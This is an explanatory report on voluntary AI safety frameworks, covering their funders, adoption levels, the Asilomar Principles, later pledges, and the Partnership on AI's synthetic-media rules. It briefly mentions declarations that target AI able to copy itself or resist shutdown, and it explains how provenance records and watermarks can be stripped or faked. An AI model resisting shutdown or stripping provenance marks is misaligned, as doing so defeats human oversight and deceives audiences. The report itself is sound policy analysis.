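# AI safety and security frameworks from think tanks and industry partnerships, and how far they have been adopted

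## Who writes voluntary AI safety frameworks, and what counts as adopting one

A voluntary AI safety framework is a set of principles, practices or thresholds for building AI safely that no law requires companies to follow. Think tanks, campaign groups and industry associations have written many of them over the past decade. The frameworks are mostly meant for companies that build foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The most demanding frameworks concern frontier models, which are among the most capable foundation models of their time.

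In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) argues that private bodies write these frameworks largely because legislation lags behind the technology. Lawmakers therefore leave the details to technical bodies and industry groups, and companies willingly supply their own rules, partly to head off stricter ones. Schiff worries that this shifts responsibility from accountable legislators to bodies that are fairly opaque and sometimes captured by the industry.

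It is hard to tell whether the frameworks have changed what companies do, even when companies have adopted them. A company can sign a framework and ignore it, or follow it exactly because its own staff wrote it.

### The six bodies

Two of the six are research institutes that write mainly for governments. RAND dates from 1948 and runs four research centres for the US government. It had revenue of $356.2 million in fiscal 2022, most of it federal money, according to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in January 2019 on a $55 million grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It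 later added $42 million, which took CSET's funds for 2019 to 2025 past $100 million. By 2025, CSET's largest donors were instead an individual, Craig Falls, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group, founded in 2014, that lobbies lawmakers and tries to persuade the public. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. That gift still largely funds the institute. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*.

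METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI agents can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. It publishes the results for companies, governments and the public. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Donations fund nearly all of its work, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

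The two partnerships have companies as members. The Partnership on AI started in 2016 with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. It writes guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It now has about 140 partners, including OpenAI, the BBC, UNICEF and the Future of Life Institute, but not Anthropic. Companies provide 53% of its revenue and philanthropies the other 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual report 2025* (2026).

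The Frontier Model Forum is a narrower group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the first time it admitted new members. It writes for its members first and for governments and researchers second. Each of the six firms has an executive on the board. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

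### The dispute over funding

The obvious objection to the partnerships is that companies fund the groups whose rules they are supposed to follow. Partnership on AI responds in *Transparency and Governance* that its main corporate donations aren't earmarked for specific purposes, that its bylaws give companies and nonprofits equal numbers of board seats, and that directors have no say over the findings of individual projects. These measures protect against a company steering a single report, but they do less to address the risk that a donor who dislikes the reports will stop giving. The Frontier Model Forum calls itself industry-supported and doesn't claim to be independent of its members, so it has little need for this kind of defence.

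Critics of the think tanks and METR point to how few donors fund them. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, backed METR and RAND together (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). The foundations Schmidt Sciences and Packard support METR and also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the Frontier Model Forum now manages. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the Future of Life Institute's board, also contributed to the fund. AI companies did too, and CSET's *Funding Policy* lists the fund, Microsoft and Nvidia among CSET's donors.

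CSET answers that its staff choose their research topics, guided by questions from policymakers, and that employees must disclose outside interests. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from AI companies and governments. The institute adds in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that no donor except Tallinn has any part in its policy positions, and that it is not part of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that critics often link to AI safety groups.

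The argument intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them and named METR as a candidate. The Substack writer Kevin Bass then alleged that METR ultimately depends on Moskovitz, whose foundation money includes Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegation without checking it, along with an estimate that the shares could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz replied that a foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that his organisation had not received the shares.

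The charge is weak as stated. METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, among its supporters, though its list is open-ended. It takes no money from AI companies and bars donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept a lot of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its tests. A milder version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. If so, some of the field's biggest donors stand to lose money when an AI company's value falls, whichever charity they fund.

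Some of the ties don't involve donors. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant that close to a client would have to step aside. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, partly explains the closeness by saying that METR has to hire people who could otherwise work at the AI companies, because the safety arguments it checks depend on fine details of how the companies train their models.

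Nobody has found a way to pay evaluators that avoids a conflict of interest. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

### Kinds of framework

The six bodies and their peers call quite different things frameworks, and some are much easier for a company to follow than others.

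| Kind | What it contains | Example | What following it would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Short statements of aims and values | The Asilomar Principles of 2017 | Very little that an outsider could check |
| Practice guide | Steps for a company to take | The Partnership on AI's guidance on releasing foundation models | Taking the steps and keeping records of them |
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | METR's 2023 proposal | Testing models, and having the safeguards ready in time |
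| Security scale | Levels of protection, each defined by the attacker it should withstand | RAND's SL1 to SL5 | Defending against attackers of that strength |
| Incident database | Records of events in which AI caused harm or, under wider definitions, nearly did | The AI Incident Database | Reporting incidents and learning from them |
| Scorecard | Grades for companies | The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Changing a practice that earned a bad grade |

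RAND's scale covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are the most valuable thing to steal because anyone who copies them can run the model.

Schiff distinguishes process standards from outcome standards, a division that does not follow the table's categories. A process standard requires a company to carry out a procedure, such as documenting where its data came from, while an outcome standard requires a result, such as a certain level of safety. Procedures are easier to verify, but a company can follow them superficially. Results matter more, but auditors struggle to measure them and companies can game the measurements. Capability thresholds have some of both problems, since a company has to run the tests properly and then act on the findings.

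Companies also publish their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models. These policies are often the first place an outside body's recommendation appears within a company.

### Five levels of adoption

"Adopting" a framework can mean anything from signing it to being legally bound by it. To separate these meanings, suppose a think tank recommends that every developer give an outside team ten working days before each release to try to get hacking help from the new model, and hold the release if the team succeeds. Corvid is an imaginary developer to which this recommendation applies.

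1. Corvid endorses the recommendation. Its chief executive signs the think tank's public statement, along with forty other people. Nobody at Corvid has to do anything differently the next morning.
2. Corvid writes the recommendation into company policy. Its frontier safety framework now promises the ten days and includes a pause commitment, meaning a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. Corvid can now break its word, though it can also quietly edit the policy.
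3. Corvid puts the recommendation into practice. An outside team gets the next model, extracts working attack code on the sixth day, and Corvid delays the launch by three weeks to fix the problem. It describes all this in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The public still has only Corvid's account.
4. Outsiders verify the practice. An auditor with access to Corvid's internal records confirms that the testers had the full ten days, that they tested the version Corvid later sold, and that the fix worked. This is a third-party audit: a check of a company's safety practices by an outside body that sees evidence the public does not.
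5. The law requires the practice. A legislature passes the ten-day rule, and a regulator can fine Corvid for launching on the eighth day.

Adoption need not follow this order. Corvid might have run such tests for years without signing anything, and a legislature might impose the rule on companies that had never heard of the think tank. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee the levels below it. If a law only required Corvid to publish a testing policy, Corvid could comply without doing the testing.

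Evidence of endorsement and policy is plentiful because companies publish both. Evidence of the later stages of adoption is much scarcer, and verification in particular is new. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR is to publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This goes well beyond taking the company's word, but it is weaker than a bank inspection because, as Gyges objects, Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

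### Three tests of influence

Even if Corvid does run the tests, the think tank may not have caused it to. Real organizations tend to be generous in crediting themselves. METR writes that it prototyped a way for developers to scale up safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. The Frontier Model Forum claims a "key role in pioneering" the same sort of policy. Both may be right, but the existence of the policies doesn't show who deserves how much credit. Other claims rest on citations. CSET lists White House and Senate reports that cite its research, and the Partnership on AI points to a citation by the US standards agency NIST. A citation shows that somebody found a text useful enough to mention, but not that a company changed how it releases a model.

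It is hard to tell whether a company has adopted a framework, partly because companies help to write them. When a Google policy resembles a paper from a body with a Google executive on its board, either may have influenced the other. Companies may also have already been doing what a framework describes. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief in July 2024 to give a baseline picture of how firms were *currently* approaching the security of their models, so a member that complied with it the next day had probably adopted nothing. The Forum's *Membership* also requires firms to have published guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks before they join, so the existence of those guidelines is little evidence of membership's effect.

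Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. These are fair reasons for secrecy, but they leave the company to decide what the public learns. This limits even good outside reviews. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. The companies had no editorial control, but they decided which of that evidence METR could disclose.

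None of this makes influence impossible to show. It does mean that every claim of influence should face three tests.

One test of a framework's influence is whether the company changed its practice after the framework was published. If Corvid had hired outside testers two years before the think tank published, the think tank didn't cause the hiring. A later change is weak evidence by itself, because plenty of things happen after a report comes out. A framework may also have influenced a change made shortly before publication, since authors often show drafts to companies months ahead.

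If the company's policy or the law copies the framework's wording or structure, that is good evidence that people read and used the framework, but it doesn't show whether they then did what it recommends. Unusual details are the best sign of copying, because a general promise to "test our models carefully" could have come from anywhere. A promise of exactly ten working days, with a hold on release if the testers succeed, very likely came from the think tank, unless the think tank had taken it from Corvid. Dates and drafts can usually show who wrote it first.

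A new law, a rival's policy, a demand from a large customer or a frightening incident could each have led a company to make the same change without the framework. If Corvid started its outside tests a month after criminals used its model to break into a hospital, the think tank can't claim much credit for the testing, even if Corvid's policy contains the think tank's recommendation word for word.

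## The Asilomar Principles and later signed statements

Signing a statement is the easiest way for a company to adopt a framework. The Future of Life Institute has written several such statements, including the 2017 Asilomar Principles. The main statements that followed call for much more, and fewer AI company leaders have signed them.

### How the principles came about

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers at Asilomar, California. Its staff had already read reports on AI's risks and opportunities, listed views on how to manage the technology, and merged those that overlapped. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and heavily revised the list in response. At Asilomar, small groups argued over the wording, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers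 then polled everyone on each version. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

A 90% bar favours wording that hardly anyone can object to. Common ground was also hard to find in such a young field. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, describing the conference as setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". Some people signed despite their doubts. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed that researchers shouldn't assume strong upper limits on what AI will be able to do, but he disliked the hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorists' use of AI.

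The 23 principles fit on about a page and fall into three groups. Five concern research, including its funding and culture. Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy, human control and the sharing of AI's benefits. The last five concern longer-term issues, including catastrophic risks and AI systems that improve or copy themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) shows 5,720 signatures.

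The signatories include DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI also endorsed the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). They endorsed the principles as individuals, however, so their signatures don't bind their employers.

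### Three principles against the later record

Principle 5 reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The companies have cooperated to some extent, for example by setting up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. They have also competed fiercely. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI, which he had helped start.

By July 2026 many people inside the companies evidently thought that voluntary cooperation might not be enough. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. That September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a coordinated pause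 is the wrong approach and that each company is responsible for deploying its own systems safely.

Under Principle 5, AI developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. It is hard to say whether anyone has broken this principle, because the Asilomar Principles don't define those standards.

Under Principle 21, catastrophic and existential risks should be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Companies have moved toward this principle. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies have since published frontier safety frameworks, some with pause commitments.

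Hassabis, who ran Google's AI work until August 2026, said that December that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Taken literally, this means the field has about a tenth of what it needs, almost ten years after he signed the Asilomar principle that safety efforts should be commensurate with the risks. The Future of Life Institute now grades companies on their safety work in its AI Safety Index.

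The record is worst on Principle 18, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed, said in 2017 that this race had already begun, with AI too stupid to tell soldiers from civilians. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract. It dropped the promise in February 2025, in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024 and partnered with the weapons maker Anduril that December on defences against drones.

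Strictly speaking, neither company broke the principle. A company can sell to one army without wanting an arms race, and the signatories never promised to stay out of military work. But the principle doesn't seem to have restrained anyone. Governments have been slow to act. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, at a forum that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored.

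Little of the progress on catastrophic risk can be credited to the Asilomar Principles either. The companies published their safety frameworks more than six years later, after ChatGPT's release and a far more specific proposal from METR. They could have taken the general idea of planning for catastrophe from many places.

### California's endorsement

On 30 August 2018 California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar Principles in a concurrent resolution, which states the legislature's opinion. It creates no duty for companies and gives regulators nothing to enforce. The Future of Life Institute announced it as "legislation", which makes it sound weightier than it was.

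In 2023, Assembly Member Hoover made another attempt, introducing a resolution on the same 23 principles. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), it would "express the support of the Legislature" for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The measure had 52 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors, and by late August 2023 it was with a judiciary committee. A California State Assembly committee's analysis described the principles as a way to encourage AI tools that improve people's lives. Few politicians of either party would oppose that, and the resolution would not require any company to change a product.

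California endorsed the principles in the same sense that Hassabis did, so a legislature's involvement doesn't by itself move a framework to the fifth level of adoption.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The institute published its next major text on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and people could check whether they complied. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The institute counts 31,810 signatories, among them Musk, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

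No leading lab paused. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that today's systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4. Musk announced xAI less than four months after signing the letter.

The letter had weaknesses as a framework. It didn't define "more powerful", and it gave labs no working method to confirm that their rivals had stopped too. A lab that paused alone would have lost ground to the others, which is the problem Principle 5 was supposed to address. Still, the demand was clear enough that anyone could see the companies had ignored it, while most of the Asilomar Principles are too vague to check in this way.

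The labs' leaders did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, named a priority but contained no specific requests. The leaders may well have meant it, but they could sign it and continue training models.

In February 2025 the institute urged countries not to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, calling the text extremely vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The complaint was fair, though a hostile reader could say the same of several of the Asilomar Principles.

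In the autumn of 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went beyond a pause and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. More than 106,000 people have signed, including Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

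No government has imposed such a ban, and the leading companies have continued to build more capable models. A company couldn't really adopt the statement, since only governments can prohibit a technology. Governments would also have to decide who judges whether scientists agree and how much public support is enough, because the statement leaves both questions open.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, published in March 2026, included the same ban in a longer programme. Its five themes are keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty and holding AI companies accountable. It also calls for compulsory off-switches for powerful systems, and a ban on systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves without human control or resist shutdown. Bannon and Rice signed again, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US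 Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The declaration hasn't led to a ban either. The institute had a smaller success that month, when Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps. They were to produce training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm. This fits the declaration's concern with protecting people, but politicians were already worried about companion apps, so the declaration may not have influenced the decision.

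Over nine years the institute has addressed its appeals first to researchers, then to companies, and then to governments. Its coalition has become politically broader but has lost most of the people who could act on its demands directly. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a government is the right body to ask if competition stops any one company from slowing down. But it makes the number of signatures very weak evidence of how AI companies behave.

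### An experiment on software developers

Signatories might still hope that an engineer who has read a text saying AI should be safe and respect privacy will make better choices at work, even if no manager enforces the text. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a version of this idea in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the main professional society for computing, and its code of ethics is among the best known in the field.

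The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant made ethical decisions in 11 short scenarios, on subjects such as collecting users' data, intellectual property, code quality and honesty towards customers. The researchers showed one group the ACM code and told its members to consider it when deciding, while a control group answered without it. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

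This result is striking because the participants had the code in front of them and an instruction to use it, whereas an engineer under deadline pressure has probably not looked at a code of ethics for years.

This is only one study, however, and 168 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Participants said what they would do in imagined situations, which may differ from what they would do at work. Some may also have given decent answers without the code, leaving little room for it to improve them.

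The result applies only partly to company pledges. It is strong evidence against the hope that engineers will act differently because their chief executive signed a set of principles. But a pledge can also work without changing anyone's mind. If Corvid, the imaginary developer, promises outside testing before every release, its managers can budget for testers and forbid a launch until the testers report, even if the engineers' ethical judgement stays the same. McNamara and colleagues didn't test budgets, release rules or public embarrassment, which are the ways a company pledge is most likely to work.

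### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two statements from the end of 2026 show that the wording of such commitments has advanced much further than their enforcement. One, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted ten companies that signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

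The developers promised to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. They also promised to create ways to shut the models down and to strengthen their internal oversight. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Governments, developers and researchers are to build a common method for evaluating risks, with special attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control over AI. They will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers, and policymakers undertook to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm.

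An outsider could check much of this, such as whether a public repository exists in a year's time. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped organise the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. The signatories also didn't agree on shared limits on risk, so two companies could find the same danger in their models and respond in opposite ways without either breaking its commitments.

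Some of the promises may not require anything new. For example, METR's access to Anthropic began in October, a month before the Paris Call, so it isn't evidence that the Call had any influence.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are closer to the Asilomar Principles. King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions among companies, government and academics, and drafted ten principles. The companies included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft.

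Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, be safe, honest and transparent by design, and spread its benefits and burdens fairly. Humans should make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and their role must be more than a formality. Governments should agree on international red lines for bioweapons, AI that copies itself unaided and attacks on critical systems.

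Much of this resembles the Asilomar Principles, whose signatories also asked for safety, human control, shared benefits and strict measures on self-replicating AI. The new text is firmer about who is responsible for harm. The 2017 principles called the designers of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, while the new wording, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court could apply the newer wording if a legislature enacted it.

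Reports conflict on whether the companies signed. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says they agreed to the principles, while Freedom Bunker's *Little Time To Lose* (2026) says none formally signed. The last account seems more likely, because royal sources cited the companies' help with drafting and their attendance at the launch as signs of voluntary support, which they would hardly have needed to do if the companies had signed.

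The principles make little practical difference. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they come with no enforcement and no duty to report, and that the foundation says it is not trying to prescribe a regulatory system. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them but said that the companies could no longer act as if they were in charge. Antena 3's *Giganții AI s-au întâlnit cu Regele Charles și au convenit 10 reguli* reports that he also mocked governments for responding to AI incidents by offering developers tax breaks and sites for data centres.

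For comparison, the White House has set deadlines for the commitments it agreed with major AI developers in September 2026. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluation partners by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses a deadline, but the public will at least know when to ask whether the companies have complied.

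### What signed statements can do without enforcement

Defenders of such texts don't usually claim they work like laws. Hassabis praised the Dumfries House work for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The King hoped the principles would sustain a wider conversation and be put to use sooner because of the relationships formed during the drafting.

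People who negotiate a safety rule need terms that mean roughly the same thing to all of them, and a joint statement can supply those terms before anyone has to vote. A statement can also make a later rule easier to pass. If a company endorses independent testing in Paris and then lobbies against a bill that requires it, a legislator can point to the company's signature. Google's retreat on weapons drew so much attention because the company had made a written promise.

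The best evidence that signed statements have an effect is the change in lab leaders' positions between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 the heads of the leading labs would not sign a letter asking for a pause. Three years later Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were asking the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. Repeated statements may have helped make that request respectable, but AI also became far more capable in those years, which could have changed their minds on its own.

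Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use his country's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI. He wants leaders to ratify it in Manchester in November 2027. If they ratify a text that contains the Dumfries House wording on responsibility for foreseeable harms, the defenders will have a much stronger case.

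## The Partnership on AI's rules for synthetic media

In February 2023 the Partnership on AI published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a framework covering images, audio and video that software has generated or altered, often so realistically that most people could not tell. Unlike those who signed the Asilomar Principles, its signatories have to report on what they have done to follow it.

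Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch, according to the Partnership on AI's *Industry leaders launch framework for responsible use of AI-generated media*. They were Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok, the dating app Bumble, the broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, the human rights group WITNESS, and the start-ups Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later.

### Duties of builders, creators and distributors

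The Partnership gives separate duties to those who build the tools, those who make content with them and those who distribute the results. One company can have all three roles.

The Partnership on AI says builders should tell users what their tools can do and what the risks are. Builders should also publish rules on permitted uses, try to enforce them, and make the output as easy to detect as they can without limiting photorealism. Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when knowing about them would change how viewers see the content. They should also explain how they got consent from the people shown, though the Partnership makes an exception for reasonable art and satire.

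When distributors "confidently detect" synthetic content made by others, they should disclose that it is synthetic. Newsrooms, which choose what they publish, should also make sure both the creator and the people depicted have consented. Social platforms mostly host what others post, so they should also look for harmful synthetic media and label it, show it to fewer people or remove it.

Direct disclosure is something the audience sees or hears, such as a label, a caption or a spoken warning, while indirect disclosure is stored in the file, where software can find it. The two are meant to work together. A builder hides a mark in each image, and a platform that finds the mark shows its users a label. Bumble and TikTok told the Partnership that they would find AI content more easily if more builders added these marks.

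An appendix lists 14 harms to prevent, including fraud, blackmail, non-consensual sexual images, the exploitation of children, market manipulation and voter deception. The Partnership doesn't rule out any technique, because the same one can create a realistic fake person for a film or for a bank scam.

The wording is fairly loose. Builders should make "best efforts" to add hidden marks. Platforms have a duty to look for AI content only when it is harmful, and a platform that barely looks will seldom detect any confidently.

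### What supporters promised, and what they reported

Supporters agree to join the Partnership's discussions and to contribute a case study every year. The Partnership does not audit or certify them. The Partnership on AI admits in *From Principles to Practices* (2024) that it could not force anyone to follow the guidance, so it enforced the reporting instead. That report analyses the first 11 case studies. The Partnership on AI (2024) released five more that November, from Meta, Microsoft, the child-safety group Thorn, the image-authentication company Truepic and researchers at Stanford.

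TikTok credits the framework most clearly. It began asking creators to disclose AI-made content and added a switch for this when they post. According to the Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the framework gave TikTok references on harmful uses, and TikTok also responded to the framework's advice on disclosure. The company found it hard to decide how much editing should require disclosure.

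OpenAI described how it built disclosure into images from its DALL·E generator. It worried that the public and policymakers would trust these disclosures too much. The Partnership praised OpenAI for explaining frankly how its thinking had changed on a related problem, detecting AI-written text.

The BBC and CBC faced nearly the same choice about using AI to disguise people's faces, and decided differently. The BBC did it in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, with a narrator explaining the technique at the start and a caption accompanying each altered face. CBC decided against disguising a source this way, partly because its audience did not yet know the technology well and partly because the software's maker took too little responsibility for how people used it. Both decisions fit the framework, so it probably helped the editors reason about the choice more than it determined what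 they decided.

Google used its case study to argue against labels that show only whether AI was involved. Such labels can make it harder for people to judge what to trust, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*. This is a fair point, because a holiday photo with a retouched sky might get the label, while a genuine war photo with a false caption would not.

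The framework's supporters provide case studies, which is more than most voluntary frameworks get. But each company chooses which episode to describe, and it can write honestly about one hard decision without reporting how often its labels work.

### How provenance data and watermarks work

Content provenance is information attached to a media file that records where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the records that follow it are called Content Credentials. They work roughly like this:

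1. The generator makes an image and writes a record naming the tool and stating that AI made the image.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the image, and adds it to the record.
3. The company signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can use a matching public key to check who signed it.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry when somebody changes the image.
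5. A platform reads the record, checks the signature and the hash, and shows its users a label.

If a forger changes the image or the record, the check will fail. But anyone can delete the whole record, and the file then looks like the billions of files that never had one. The signature shows only who vouches for the record, and the record could still be false.

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in a file's pixels or sound. It remains when someone deletes the record attached to the file, but only a matching detector can find it. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for public detectors from 13 companies. It found detectors for six and fooled all but one.

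The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) warns that screenshots, file compression and ordinary image editors can remove watermarks fairly easily. People can also add a false watermark to a real photo by running it through an AI generator, which a politician might do to pass off a damaging photo as AI-generated.

### One video from Sora to eight platforms

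In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora app and posted it to eight social platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). The video's route to those platforms shows four places where a label can be lost.

The first is the generator. The reporters' clip carried Content Credentials that labeled it as AI-generated and listed OpenAI as the issuer. However, the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark, so a clip from an app built on it would have started without either.

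Videos can also lose their credentials when they are downloaded. Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. A user who ran similar tests for *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* found credentials only on videos downloaded without the visible watermark, although OpenAI said that all Sora videos had them.

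The reporters' clip kept its credentials through both earlier stages, but all eight platforms removed them at upload. Platforms usually convert uploads into new files, and the credentials survive only if the platform's software copies them across.

A platform can still read the record before discarding it and show a label, but only YouTube told its users anything. It put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, where people had to click to find them, and did not mention AI.

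Meta and Pinterest had committed to labelling AI images but not video, and Snapchat had no apparent link to the standard. TikTok and LinkedIn have less of an excuse, because both had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video.

### Larger tests of the platforms

One video is a tiny sample, but Indicator's two larger audits also found that most platforms missed a lot of AI content.

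| Test | Sample | Labelled as AI-made or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%); the best platform, Pinterest, managed 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |

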